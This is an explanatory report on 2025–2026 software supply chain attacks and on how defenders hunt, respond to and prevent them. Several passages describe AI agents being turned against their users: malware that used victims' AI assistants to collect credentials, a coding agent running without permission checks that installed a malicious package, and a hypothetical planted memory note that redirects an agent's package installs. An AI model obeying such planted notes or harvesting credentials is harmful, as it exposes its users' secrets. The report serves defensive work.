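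Afterwards, the hunter can write a rule that raises an alarm when any build job reads a cloud key and then contacts a new domain. This rule could catch a different group next year, while one that names the thief's domain would catch only attacks that use that domain. The hunter knows from last week's data that the broader rule would raise about six alarms a week, most of them false, which this firm could probably handle. CrowdStrike says its hunters' findings led to more than a million new detections and possible preventions in a year, but it doesn't say how many involved supply chains.

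### Searching backwards from the Axios attack

Hunters can also start with a known attack and search for earlier signs of the same attacker. AWS did this after Sapphire Sleet compromised Axios in March 2026. The indicators and methods from that attack led AWS analysts to a domain registered in 2025. In the domain's history, they found that the group had added a malicious file to the npm package *typo-crypto* in March 2025. The file was called *core.js*, which made it look like part of *core-js*, a legitimate package.

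AWS then compared several attacks and found that they shared malicious npm packages, install scripts and code. Partly because of this overlap, AWS attributed the attacks to Sapphire Sleet with medium confidence. A shared domain alone would have been weaker evidence, because domains and servers can change hands. AWS at first implied that the group had tricked a maintainer in every case, but corrected this in August to exclude *typo-crypto*. It is still unclear how the group got into that package.

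AWS reported the package to OSV's public database of malicious packages and passed the indicators to GuardDuty, its service for detecting threats in customers' accounts. Other companies could then search their own records. But AWS published its findings in July 2026, so a company checking for the original attack needed records from 16 months earlier. Taz Wake, a SANS instructor quoted by Pogorelec, advises defenders to consider how long they keep evidence and whether an intruder could have altered it.

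Searching network records for the domain could also miss an affected company. The malicious file activated only on a particular input, so a company could have installed the package without triggering it, and its network records would not show the domain. The company would also have to search its installation records or SBOMs for the package.

The SANS survey warns against building hunts around known file hashes and addresses, because attackers change them easily. That is good advice for finding a new attack, but the *typo-crypto* discovery shows that old indicators still help trace a known attacker's history.

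### What hides the traces

The worked hunt relied on the firm having all five kinds of record, but many companies don't have them all, particularly for build machines. CrowdStrike notes that build pipelines often have long-lived credentials and very little monitoring while they run. Its own model begins on a machine with CrowdStrike's software installed, and a build machine that a company rents for a few minutes may not have it.

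Wiping build machines after each task, a common security measure, can make this worse. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend it so that an intruder can't remain on a machine between jobs, but it also erases any process and file records stored there. The firm can keep those records by sending them elsewhere while the job is running. Otherwise the first two rows of the table will be empty, and the hunter will have to start with the cloud log and work back to the build job that held the key.

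Cloud records are also often incomplete. In the SANS survey, respondents most often mentioned gaps in cloud logs and in identity telemetry, the records of who logged in and how. A third said cloud infrastructure was the hardest environment to hunt in, more than chose any other. This is a serious problem for supply chain hunts because attackers so often use stolen developer keys to get into cloud systems.

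Even a complete log may not look suspicious, because a thief with a valid key makes the same kinds of requests as the key's owner. Vanderlee and Carrera suggest watching for long-lived keys used from unfamiliar addresses or regions. This catches careless thieves, but others can avoid detection by renting a connection near the victim. The intruders in the February telephone case used an address that matched the employee's location.

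Malware can also send stolen data through sites that the victim trusts. When TeamPCP's malware published stolen data in a new repository in the victim's GitHub account, the network records would have shown only a connection to GitHub, which a build machine may contact all day. A hunter would have a better chance of noticing the repository in GitHub's audit log. The malware in LiteLLM instead sent its data to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

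That malware was hard to notice in other ways too. SentinelOne, which sells security monitoring software, found that it tried to install a program named after legitimate system-monitoring tools. The program waited five minutes before using the network, then contacted its server every 50 minutes, or about 29 times a day. A hunter who looked only for heavy traffic would miss it. A search for rare domains that a machine contacts at regular intervals would work better.

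A hunter who opens a suspicious address in a browser could wrongly conclude that it is safe. AWS has seen servers that give a harmless file to an ordinary web browser and send the malware only to the program that the attacker expects.

### Coding agents can look like intruders

A coding agent preparing the clinic firm's assistant for release might install packages, open shells, read a configuration file full of keys and contact several new domains, all within a minute. This harmless activity would match the first three rows of the table, and hunters have to examine more of it as more developers use agents.

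CrowdStrike words its figure for the increase inconsistently. Its full report puts leads triggered by AI agents at "2.5x the rate of human-triggered leads", which would mean agents trigger five leads for every two that people trigger. But in a press release, CrowdStrike (2026) said that agent-triggered leads "grew at 2.5x the rate" of human-triggered ones, which compares their growth. In a blog post, CrowdStrike (2026) said agents produce "2.5x more" leads than manual activity. This again compares the number of leads, although "2.5x more" could strictly mean 3.5 times as many.

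Agent-triggered leads can grow faster than human-triggered leads and still be a small part of the work. For example, if agent-triggered leads rose from 10 a day to 35 while human-triggered leads rose from 1,000 to 2,000, the agents' leads would have grown 2.5 times as fast but would still make up less than 2% of the total.

The figure is most likely a level rather than a growth rate. The full report and the blog post support that reading, as does Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior At 2.5 Times The Rate* (2026), which dates the figure to the first quarter of 2026. The full report mentions "significant growth" in the same sentence as the figure, which may explain the press release's wording. CrowdStrike hasn't published the counts behind the ratio, so outsiders can't check it.

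The figure measures how much hunters have to examine, not how many attacks agents cause. It also can't show that an agent is riskier than a person, as the Expert Insights headline might suggest, because that would require knowing how many agents and people there were and how much each did. An agent that runs hundreds of commands an hour will probably produce more leads than a developer who runs ten, even if each command is equally safe.

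Sometimes the agent did start malware. On March 24, 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was running with its permission checks turned off on a SentinelOne customer's Mac. During its normal work, it updated LiteLLM to one of the malicious versions that TeamPCP had published that day, without anyone typing an install command.

SentinelOne's software reacted when Python started a separate process to decode a block of disguised text and run the result as code. It did not have to identify the package as malicious first. The software stopped the whole chain of processes, covering 424 related events in under 44 seconds. It also traced the chain back through several shells and a package manager to Claude Code. Without this link, a hunter might see only an unexplained Python process.

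SentinelOne's account is partly an advertisement, and it is inconsistent. The company says the software blocked the malicious code before it could run, but also that it caught the code "mid-execution". Most likely, the first stage started and the software stopped the code before it reached the stage that steals credentials. SentinelOne also doesn't say how often the same rule interrupts harmless work by agents, which a customer would need to know.

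The first block came from automatic detection and involved no hunter. A hunter would be needed afterwards to find out whether the malicious version had reached machines without SentinelOne's software, or had arrived in a way the software didn't recognise.

### Do intruders still behave the same way?

CrowdStrike says that what intruders do after getting in remains "largely unchanged", even though AI is helping people find more software flaws. If so, hunters can look for the same behaviour however the intruder got in. CrowdStrike was discussing vulnerabilities, not supply chains, so applying the claim to supply chain attacks requires separate evidence.

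Some evidence suggests that threat hunters can still find AI-enabled attacks by looking for familiar behaviour. The techniques CrowdStrike saw most often in the year to June 2026 were running commands through scripting tools, finding out which user account was active, and disguising malicious activity as legitimate. CrowdStrike says this pattern is consistent with earlier years. When the North Korean group FAMOUS CHOLLIMA attacked developers through AI-centred editors, the attack still left ordinary process, file and network records. LiteLLM was also compromised with conventional credential-stealing malware, even though the malware was hidden in AI software and a coding agent installed it on at least one machine. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) similarly says that AI brought no "sea change for practical defense", though that statement is about defence in general.

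However, CrowdStrike's rankings are a poor test of the claim. Its hunters look for known kinds of behaviour, so they are more likely to find intruders who behave in familiar ways. The categories are also so broad that the Nx malware, which used victims' own AI assistants to search for secrets, could count as just another program running a command. And this year CrowdStrike added automated attacks to data that had covered only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, so the comparison with earlier years is not exact.

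CrowdStrike also found that financially motivated activity by intruders who know how to exploit cloud systems rose 171% in a year, and that some groups now steal data from online services without touching a computer that the victim monitors. A hunter who searches only laptops and servers will miss these thefts.

The claim is probably right for credential theft through packages, because a thief still has to read the keys, send them out and use them. But this helps hunters less than it used to. If the thief reaches the cloud within minutes, hunters who search monthly will find the attack long after the damage is done, which is a good reason to turn successful searches into automatic rules. Hunters also rely on honest developers behaving differently from thieves, and coding agents are narrowing that difference.

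### How far does AI help sort the leads?

The most detailed public record of AI use in such an investigation comes from an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch whose laptop froze on the day of the March LiteLLM attack. The company's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* includes the engineer's full conversation with Claude Code.

The AI-assisted editor Cursor had started an MCP server, which needed LiteLLM and downloaded the malicious version six minutes after its upload. The malware soon had about 11,000 processes running on the laptop, and the engineer forced the laptop to restart at 11:09 UTC. No security alarm had gone off. Four minutes after the restart, the engineer asked Claude Code to find out what had happened.

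Claude first answered, wrongly, that the strange Python commands were "not malware" but the normal way that tools such as Claude Code pass code to Python, and it attributed them to an agent stuck in a loop. SentinelOne's software treated the same behaviour as malicious on another machine that day. The engineer then typed in the start of the disguised text from a photograph of the screen. Claude decoded it but still described it as looking like its own tooling. Later it suggested that a Cursor update had gone wrong.

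The engineer kept asking, and Claude eventually searched the installed packages for the same disguised text. At 11:40, 27 minutes after the investigation began, it found the text in a file belonging to LiteLLM. Claude then worked out how the package had been installed, listed the credentials that the malware might have taken and noticed that the public source code had no matching release. The engineer had Claude download a fresh copy in an isolated container, without running it, to confirm that PyPI was still distributing the malware.

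The engineer emailed PyPI at 11:58, the same minute as the first report in PyPI's timeline. The engineer, who had no training in security research and was working with an AI agent, therefore probably sent the first warning about one of the year's most serious supply chain attacks.

Claude was very good at the laborious parts of the investigation, such as reading system logs, searching package caches and putting events in order. It was much worse at judging whether the activity was malicious. The engineer suggests that Claude discounted the possibility of malware because any one person is so unlikely to be the first to discover a new attack. That assumption is sensible for most frozen laptops, but threat hunters have to find the exceptions. This is only one case, and newer models may judge better.

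A search of the disk settled whether Claude Code or a package had produced the commands. Claude Code's logs might have contained the commands if it had produced them, but no logs covered the time of the crash. The search found the same text on the disk, as expected if a package had produced the commands. A team that uses AI to sort leads should ask for a check that can distinguish between the possible explanations before it accepts an innocent one.

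Vendors report large gains from AI. In March 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced "5x faster investigations" and "3x higher triage accuracy" from a system of AI agents built with NVIDIA. The FutureSearch case makes the speed claim plausible. The accuracy claim is hard to interpret. If accuracy means the share of correct verdicts, it can triple only from a third or less, so CrowdStrike may be measuring something else.

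Threat hunters seem to have become more cautious about AI, or at least less likely to plan on adding it. Muncaster reports that 39% of respondents to the 2026 SANS survey planned to add AI or machine learning to their hunting, while Pogorelec puts the figure at a third. Both give 48% for the year before. SANS thinks teams are moving from plans to actual use, but the drop could also mean that some tried the tools and were disappointed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*, SANS has also warned that unstructured use of AI can produce results that nobody can validate.

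A company like CrowdStrike gets millions of leads a day, so it must let software dismiss most of them. A smaller team can be more careful with the few that involve credentials. There, AI can collect the records and propose an explanation, which a person then checks before closing the lead.

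## What do response teams do once a malicious package is found?

By the time someone confirms that a package is malicious, it may already have run on many machines and copied their keys. The attack on Axios on March 31, 2026, shows how little time the response team has.

### The Axios attack, minute by minute

Axios is a library that programs use to exchange data with websites. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the lead maintainer's account of the break-in. Someone posing as a company's founder invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a Microsoft Teams meeting. There, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date. The "update" was a remote-control program that gave the attacker the maintainer's npm login.

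The attacker added a dependency called *plain-crypto-js* to Axios without changing Axios's own code. The dependency's install script downloaded another remote-control program. The times below come from the maintainer's account and from Huntress, a security company that monitors its customers' computers.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| March 30, 23:59 | The attacker publishes the malicious version of *plain-crypto-js* |
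| March 31, 00:05 | Socket's scanner flags it as malware |
| 00:21 | The attacker publishes Axios 1.14.1, which depends on it |
| 00:23 | A Mac belonging to a Huntress customer runs the malware |
| About 01:00 | The attacker publishes a second bad version, 0.30.4, and deletes users' warnings from GitHub |
| 01:38 | Another maintainer starts work on a warning label for the bad versions |
| 01:49 | A Huntress analyst notices the same strange file at several companies |
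| 03:15 | npm removes both Axios versions |
| 03:29 | npm removes *plain-crypto-js* |

The infection at 00:23 came 89 seconds after the release, too soon for anyone to have intervened. Sophos saw widespread effects among its customers by 01:00.

In the Axios compromise, a scanner flagged the malicious dependency 16 minutes before Axios began to use it, but removal took more than three hours. The attacker also controlled the lead maintainer's GitHub account and used it to delete warnings. Tafani-Dereeper (2026) explains in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* that the other maintainer contacted npm directly because their account had fewer rights than the hijacked one and could not lock it out. The post that Huntress calls the first public alarm reached its analysts at 02:56, almost two hours after the attacker deleted the earlier warnings.

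Government advice came even later. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* (2026) is dated April 1, after npm had removed the packages. Such an advisory can help a company clean up an infection but can't prevent it.

### How many machines did it infect?

Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, or about 1.8 million every three hours at an even rate. The number of infected machines was probably far lower, partly because that figure includes every version of Axios. Which version a project receives depends on a rule in its settings, as these examples from Tafani-Dereeper show.

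| Rule | Versions it allows | Could it fetch a malicious version? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30.3 | Only that one | No |
| ~1.13.4 | 1.13.4 or later, but below 1.14.0 | No |
| ~1.14.0 | 1.14.0 or later, but below 1.15.0 | Yes, 1.14.1 |
| ^1.0.0 | 1.0.0 or later, but below 2.0.0 | Yes, 1.14.1 |

A project with a permissive version rule was still safe if its lockfile, which records the exact version of each dependency to install, listed an older version of Axios. The SANS Institute says companies that had turned off install scripts in their build pipelines were also protected.

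PyPI estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version automatically. If Axios's users behaved the same way, 700,000 to 900,000 of the 1.8 million downloads would have been of a malicious version. The number of machines that downloaded it would be lower still because, as with LiteLLM, some pipelines would have downloaded it repeatedly.

The 1.8 million is only a rough ceiling because some errors could make it too low. A company that keeps its own copy of npm packages may download Axios once and pass it to hundreds of machines. The attack also began just after midnight UTC, when the download rate may have differed from the weekly average. At the low end, the security company Huntress has a firm count of at least 135 computers that contacted the attackers' server, but it covers only Huntress's customers.

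An infection also did not always give the attackers control. Tafani-Dereeper found that the Linux malware crashed inside containers after sending the attackers a list of file names. NVISO's *The Axios npm supply chain incident* (2026) reports that cases among NVISO's customers were mainly on developers' workstations and in Docker containers, so this bug may have limited the damage considerably.

### Finding every copy

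Suppose the clinic firm learns on the morning of March 31 that Axios was compromised. Its team needs to search lockfiles, SBOMs and the logs of every build that ran between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC, because Axios may be a transitive dependency that the firm's developers didn't choose themselves. Huntress, for example, found *plain-crypto-js* inside a WordPress tool.

Inspecting an infected machine can be misleading. After running, the malware deleted its install script and replaced the package's settings file with a clean copy. United Nations University warns that neither npm's built-in audit command nor a manual review of the installed files would reveal the attack. But Huntress points out that the presence of a *plain-crypto-js* folder is evidence of infection, even if its contents look harmless. If a company has since wiped an infected build machine, the folder is gone too, and responders have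 only the logs to check.

The search gets harder when attacks overlap. TeamPCP attacked Trivy, LiteLLM and *telnyx*, and Sapphire Sleet attacked Axios, all within 13 days. CrowdStrike notes that each attack needs its own investigation and clean-up, so a small team could still have been replacing keys after one attack when the next began.

### Stopping the malware and keeping the evidence

Next, the team blocks the bad versions in the firm's own package store and blocks connections to the attackers' server. It should do this even after npm removes the packages. Upwind, a cloud security company, found that some download caches were still serving the malicious files, and that two other packages carried the same malware.

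The team then disconnects infected machines from the network. It should avoid restarting or wiping them until it has copied the evidence. On Linux, the malware did not survive a restart, so restarting would stop it but could also destroy traces in memory.

Some evidence is outside the firm and disappears quickly. Huntress's analysts had a copy of the Windows remote-control program by 02:17 UTC. Eight minutes later the attackers' server was responding only intermittently, and the analysts' test machines could no longer download the program.

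Having that copy of the program mattered because analysts disagree about what it did. Huntress says the program surveyed each victim's files and reported to the attackers every minute. Tafani-Dereeper read the code and found that the Windows version never started its main function, so it only arranged to download itself again at each login. A response team shouldn't rely on this bug, since the attackers could have supplied a corrected version at the next login.

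Deleting the package isn't enough, because it only delivered the malware, which then ran from elsewhere on the machine. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) advises treating the developer's machine as already breached. Trent cites research by the security company Qualys on another campaign, in which the malware stole credentials even when someone cancelled the installation after its script had started. Cleaning the machine also doesn't stop a thief from using a key they have already copied.

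### Replacing credentials in the right order

The team lists every credential the malware could have read, cancels each one and issues a replacement. United Nations University advises teams to "revoke and reissue" instead of changing keys in place. If someone creates a new key but forgets to cancel the old one, the thief can still use the old one.

Response teams have to create and store the new keys on a clean machine. If an engineer types a new password or saves a new token on an infected laptop, the malware can steal it within a minute, and the firm will wrongly believe it is safe.

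The same thing can happen across a whole organisation if some old credentials still work while the team issues new ones. Trivy's developers took a few days to replace their credentials after the break-in of late February 2026, according to the attack's public vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33634. The attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials, which might explain the attacker's return on March 19. Aqua Security, which owns Trivy, says only that the replacement was incomplete.

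Even then, Aqua Security failed to lock the attackers out. On March 22, while bringing in the incident response company Sygnia, it noticed that they had returned and made some of its internal repositories public.

The safest approach is to cancel every exposed credential before issuing any replacements, but this can stop a business from working. OpenAI faced a similar problem when one of its build jobs ran the malicious version of Axios, according to its report *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The job had access to the certificate that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications, including ChatGPT and Codex. A thief with that certificate could have made malware look like OpenAI's software.

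OpenAI concluded from the timing of the job that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, but replaced it anyway. It delayed cancelling the old one because immediate cancellation could have stopped customers from installing or opening genuine applications, and it gave users until May 8 to update. Meanwhile, it worked with Apple to block approval of new software signed with the old certificate. Macs would block unapproved software by default, so the delay carried only a small risk. A stolen cloud key has no such second check, so a team should cancel it at once.

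### One missed credential at Grafana Labs

The case of Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, shows the harm a single oversight can cause. On May 11, 2026, its build machines ran malware from an attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries. The company detected the malware the same day and quickly replaced many tokens.

When Grafana Labs replaced its credentials, it missed one. *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the team believed, based on the data available at the time, that it had replaced them all. On May 14 an attacker used the remaining credential and began copying all the company's repositories. The attacker published a ransom demand the next evening. The security team learned of it on the morning of May 16, and the company refused to pay.

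The second response was much broader. After confirming the break-in, the team took about three and a half hours to suspend every application connected to its GitHub account, including those it had no reason to suspect. Late on May 17, about 39 hours after it heard about the ransom demand, the team finished replacing or suspending every credential the attacker might have reached.

Unlike the first response, the second did not depend on having a correct list of stolen credentials. The second approach is harder to justify when nobody has seen any misuse, because suspending everything interrupts work. A reasonable compromise is to replace every credential that an affected build job could have reached, even without evidence that the malware read it.

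### Looking for keys the thief created

A team also has to check what an attacker did with a stolen key before it was cancelled. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, reports that an attacker got a European Commission cloud key through the Trivy attack on March 19. The same day, the attacker ran a tool to search for more secrets. The attacker also used the stolen key to create a new access key for an existing user, which made the later activity harder to notice. If the Commission had cancelled only the stolen key, the attacker could have kept using the new one.

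Aqua Security published safe versions and indicators of compromise on March 20. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts on March 24, and the Commission shut off the keys the next day. By then the attacker had taken about 92 gigabytes of compressed data relating to up to 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service. The extortion group ShinyHunters published the data on March 28.

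One of the alerts on March 24 was for unusually heavy network traffic, which suggests the attacker was copying data that day. If so, replacing the exposed keys when Aqua Security's warning came out might have prevented much of the theft, provided someone also found the new key. CrowdStrike saw thieves use credentials from the Trivy attack inside other victims' cloud accounts within hours, so for some organisations, replacing keys even on March 20 would have been too late.

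### Rebuilding from clean sources

A remote-control program lets an attacker change almost anything on a machine, so a team usually can't prove it has fully cleaned an infected machine. Erasing the machine and reinstalling it from known good copies is safer. The team also has to check any software the machine built, since customers may have received it.

At Grafana Labs, most of the work was checking and securing repositories. The company stopped all non-critical code changes on May 18 and began lifting the freeze on May 26. Before a team could resume work on a repository, someone had to review it fully and switch it to short-lived credentials. Staff scanned 1,200 repositories, audited 280 GitHub applications and carried out 2,300 reviews for unauthorised changes in one critical repository.

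Grafana Labs says the attacker downloaded its code but did not alter it. Yet its timeline includes a malicious commit on May 14 and changes that the company reversed on May 17. The claim probably refers to the software that customers receive. Mandiant, a Google-owned incident response company that independently audited the logs, reported no evidence of tampering in public repositories or in production repositories delivered to users.

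LiteLLM also called in Mandiant and resumed its releases only after a forensic audit, according to Hartman (2026). An audit can confirm that an attacker has gone, but it can't prevent later attacks, and LiteLLM was compromised again that October.

### How a report reaches other defenders

A team should report the package as soon as it has confirmed the malware, without waiting for the clean-up to finish. The Axios case is a good reason to report to the registry as well as to the project, because the attacker may control the project's account. After that, the information travels through public databases:

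1. The registry removes the package, which prevents most new installations but does nothing for machines that already have it.
2. Someone submits a report to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that maintains a public collection of reports on malicious packages.
3. OSV, a public database run by Google, imports the report. Each entry gets a number beginning with MAL and lists the affected package and versions in a format that software can read.
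4. Companies' scanners compare that list with their own dependencies.

Vanderlee and Carrera recommend OSV-Scanner, a free tool, for the last step. They explain that OSV entries specify exact version ranges, so a scanner that uses them raises fewer false alarms than one that looks for similar names. The clinic firm could check all its projects this way without reading any news reports about Axios.

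Large companies can automate the reporting too. In late 2025, AWS detected about 150,000 npm packages published to collect cryptocurrency rewards. Its system registered each one with the OpenSSF within 30 minutes of detecting it. But the first known Axios infection took only 89 seconds, so shared reports mainly protect people who install a package later and help earlier victims discover that they were affected.

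### Amazon's response to Nx and Shai-Hulud

AWS has described how its teams handled two attacks in 2025. In August, staff noticed unusual AI prompts from the Nx malware. Within 30 minutes, they set up an incident command, a group with authority to direct the response. The teams first identified which Amazon services and machines the attack might have affected. They then blocked the malicious packages across the company, investigated and repaired affected machines, and looked for other ways attackers could get in.

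AWS also changed Amazon Q, one of the AI assistants that the malware had tried to use. It added instructions to refuse requests to collect credentials, and tightened the modes in which the assistant runs with few permission checks. Most companies can't make such changes to the assistants they use, but they can limit what those assistants may do.

When the Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September, AWS began responding within seven minutes of the packages' publication. Its staff reported the packages to the OpenSSF and warned customers whose accounts showed suspicious activity. They used generative AI to help write a program that ran the worm safely in a sandbox and revealed the kinds of credentials it targeted. They also used AI to interpret the worm's disguised code, which led them to more indicators of compromise and affected packages.

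AWS's response times for the two attacks aren't directly comparable, because the 30 minutes began when staff noticed strange behaviour and the seven minutes began when the attackers published the packages. The seven minutes presumably refers only to an early batch, since the worm went on infecting packages after its release. Both figures measure how quickly the response started, and AWS doesn't say how long it took to finish.

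AWS's use of AI is plausible because decoding disguised text takes a lot of work and an AI assistant did it well in the FutureSearch investigation of LiteLLM. But AWS doesn't report how much time the AI saved or how often it made mistakes.

AWS says it later responded faster partly because of what it learned from Nx. A smaller company can get some of the same benefit by rehearsing. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend separate plans for a hijacked package, a dependency confusion attack, a compromised build pipeline and a compromised developer's machine, because the team would start from different evidence in each case.

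### What else to check when AI systems are involved

If the clinic firm's assistant or its developers' coding agents ran on an infected machine, the team has to replace model API keys as well as cloud keys and passwords. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations* (2026) reports that an August 2026 version of the worm searched 469 places for credentials, including the settings of AI development tools, up from 189 places in earlier versions. The count comes from GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed secrets.

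If the firm runs a LiteLLM gateway, it has to cancel each key stored in it through the company that issued the key, and check each account for unexplained use.

The team then needs to examine the agents' settings. A file that lists MCP servers can contain commands that run whenever the agent starts, and an instruction file can specify where a coding agent gets its packages. If an attacker changed either file and the firm restores it from a recent backup, the attack could begin again on the rebuilt machine. The team should compare these files with versions saved before the infection and reinstall any add-ons from clean copies.

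An agent's memory poses a similar problem. Some agents save notes from earlier tasks and consult them later. An attacker who could write to those notes might add a false note that the firm always installs its packages from a certain address, and the agent would mistake it for an ordinary preference. The safest remedy is to restore the memory to its state before the attack or erase it. A person or a separate agent should do this, because the affected agent may be following the false note.

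Whether the firm can still trust a model depends mostly on whether the attacker could have changed it. Malware that only read credentials would leave the model unchanged, unless those credentials let the attacker replace the model file or add training data. For a downloaded model, the team can fetch a new copy from the original publisher or compare the file's hash with one recorded before the attack and stored elsewhere.

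A model the firm trained itself is harder to confirm as safe. If an attacker could have altered the training data, the team should compare the data with an earlier copy. Testing the finished model is a poor substitute because current scanners miss many kinds of backdoor. If the team finds changes it can't explain, it should go back to an earlier model or retrain from the older data.

None of the post-mortems from Aqua Security, Grafana Labs, OpenAI and CERT-EU mentions checking an agent's memory or a model's training data, so this advice is based on how such systems work, with little evidence from real incidents. Most firms should replace their keys first, because attackers have been stealing them. The clinic firm's assistant uses another company's model, so the firm's team would have no weights to check and could concentrate on the keys, the settings and any saved memory.

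## Which preventive measures reduce the number of attacks to hunt?

Cleaning up after one malicious package can take weeks, as it did at Grafana Labs, so keeping the package off the firm's machines takes much less work. Two simple rules, waiting before installing new versions and not running install scripts, would have stopped many of the best-known package attacks of 2025 and 2026. The attacks that get past these rules tend to be quieter, so hunters would have fewer attacks to find, but those would be harder to detect.

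### Cooldowns

Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping a project's dependencies up to date, opens a pull request when a new version of a dependency comes out. Since July 2026, it has waited until the version has been public for at least three days, unless the project chooses a different period. Security updates are exempt from this delay, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

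GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026. It says a cooldown could have filtered out most of the malicious versions that registries removed quickly, but does not say how many of the 21 incidents involved such versions. Applying a three-day wait to some known cases gives mixed results.

| Case | How long the malicious code was available | Would a three-day wait have blocked it? |
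|---|---|---|
| *debug* and *chalk*, 2025 | About two hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About two and a half hours | Yes |
| Axios, 2026 | Less than three hours | Yes |
| Nx, 2025 | Four to twelve hours | Yes |
| Trivy's pipeline component, March 2026 | About twelve hours | Probably not, because old version tags pointed to new code |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | About five weeks | No |
| *function-flag*, from the MALFEX campaign | More than two years | No |

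Widely reported attacks usually involve popular packages, so reviews of those attacks make cooldowns look more effective than they would be for obscure packages like *function-flag*.

A one-day wait would have blocked the same four attacks as a three-day wait. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend at least 24 hours, and Robert notes that pnpm, an alternative to npm's package manager, has waited 24 hours by default since April 2026. A longer wait gives some protection against attacks that take longer to discover, but it also delays ordinary bug fixes, including any that fix a security hole but aren't labelled as security updates.

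Dependabot delays only its own proposals. If a developer or a coding agent runs an install command, the package manager may still fetch a version published two minutes earlier. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, cites an estimate by the security company Bloom Security that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. The clinic firm should therefore set the waiting period in its package manager. It should also check the package manager's version, because Vanderlee and Carrera warn that some old versions silently ignore the setting.

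### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

One objection to cooldowns is that if everyone waits three days to install a new version, people may simply discover any malware three days later. In some attacks, the people who raised the alarm had already installed the malicious code. The first warning about LiteLLM in March probably came from an engineer whose laptop had frozen, and Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor because logins had become slow.

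Automated scanners examine packages as soon as they appear, without waiting for a victim. Socket's scanner flagged the malicious dependency in the Axios attack six minutes after it was published, before Axios had begun to use it. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) credits an AI package scanner from the security company StepSecurity with detecting the TanStack attack in May 2026. Security companies also seem to have owned all 15 outside machines that installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package. A maintainer can also notice a release that they didn't make, even if nobody has installed it.

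This reply is convincing for malware that scanners recognise, but scanners miss a lot. When Montaruli and colleagues limited their detector to about as many false alarms as PyPI's maintainers said they could check, it missed more than half of the malicious releases. If everyone waited three days, there would be no early users to report the missed releases, which would reach all users on the fourth day.

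Some people use a one-day cooldown, some use three days and many use none, so those who wait longest benefit from warnings raised by people who installed the package sooner. This is a little unfair, but it is no reason for the clinic firm to skip the cooldown.

Registries can reduce the number of attacks to hunt by scanning packages before releasing them. npm now offers staged publishing, which holds back a new version until a maintainer approves it. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), the maintainer can approve the version only after npm has finished scanning it for malware. But staging is optional, and an attacker with their own account can approve their own package.

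### Blocking install scripts

npm 12 no longer runs a dependency's install scripts unless the project has explicitly allowed them. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains that developers can review the scripts waiting for approval and save their decisions in the project's settings file, where colleagues can see them. The project's own scripts still run.

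The block also covers packages that need compiling, so some legitimate packages will stop working until someone approves them. npm used to start compiling automatically if it found a build file, even when the package had no install script.

npm 12 also refuses dependencies that come directly from a Git repository or a web address instead of the registry, unless the user allows them. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), Git dependencies are restricted because a settings file in one could make npm run a program chosen by the attacker, even if the user had turned install scripts off.

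These defaults would have stopped the malware in the Axios and Nx attacks from starting during installation. In the comparison of npm detectors, 72% of malicious releases used suspicious install scripts, so blocking install scripts should stop a large share of familiar npm malware. But the defaults don't stop code that runs when a program loads the package, as in the August 2026 npm campaign, and they don't apply to Python packages such as LiteLLM.

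The protection also depends on how carefully people approve scripts. A hurried developer, or an agent told to get the build working, could approve every script on the list and restore most of the old risk.

### Fixed versions and PyPI's 14-day rule

A project can avoid unexpected updates by specifying exact dependency versions. OtterSec's *How to survive supply-chain attacks* recommends removing the caret (^), which permits newer versions, and installing with *npm ci*, which follows the lockfile and so also fixes the versions of transitive dependencies.

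Pinning dependencies to fixed versions protected users of LiteLLM's official container image in March 2026, but a project can't stay on old versions forever, since it would miss security fixes. Any update could bring in a malicious version, so pinning works best with a cooldown.

Pinning an exact version number does not fully protect PyPI users, because a release can contain several files, such as one for each operating system, and maintainers could add more files years later. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted release. Someone who had pinned the version but not the file's hash might then have installed it. A cooldown that counted from the release date rather than each file's upload date would not have blocked it either.

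PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. The code changed on July 8, 2026, according to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). The rule seems to disrupt few projects. A query in *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* found that, since the start of 2025, 1,295 projects had added files to a release at least 14 days after publishing it. They often did so to support a new version of Python, and they can publish a new release instead. Among the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added support for Python 3.14 in this way.

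Vanderlee and Carrera write that the rule stops attackers from poisoning old releases "as observed in the LiteLLM and Telnyx compromises". This appears to be a mistake, because the rule would not have prevented either attack. The LiteLLM attackers published new versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which the rule would still allow. The two attacks only restarted a discussion that had begun in January 2024. The rule does close a real gap, but as far as PyPI knows, nobody has yet abused the ability to add files to old releases.

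### Short-lived publishing credentials

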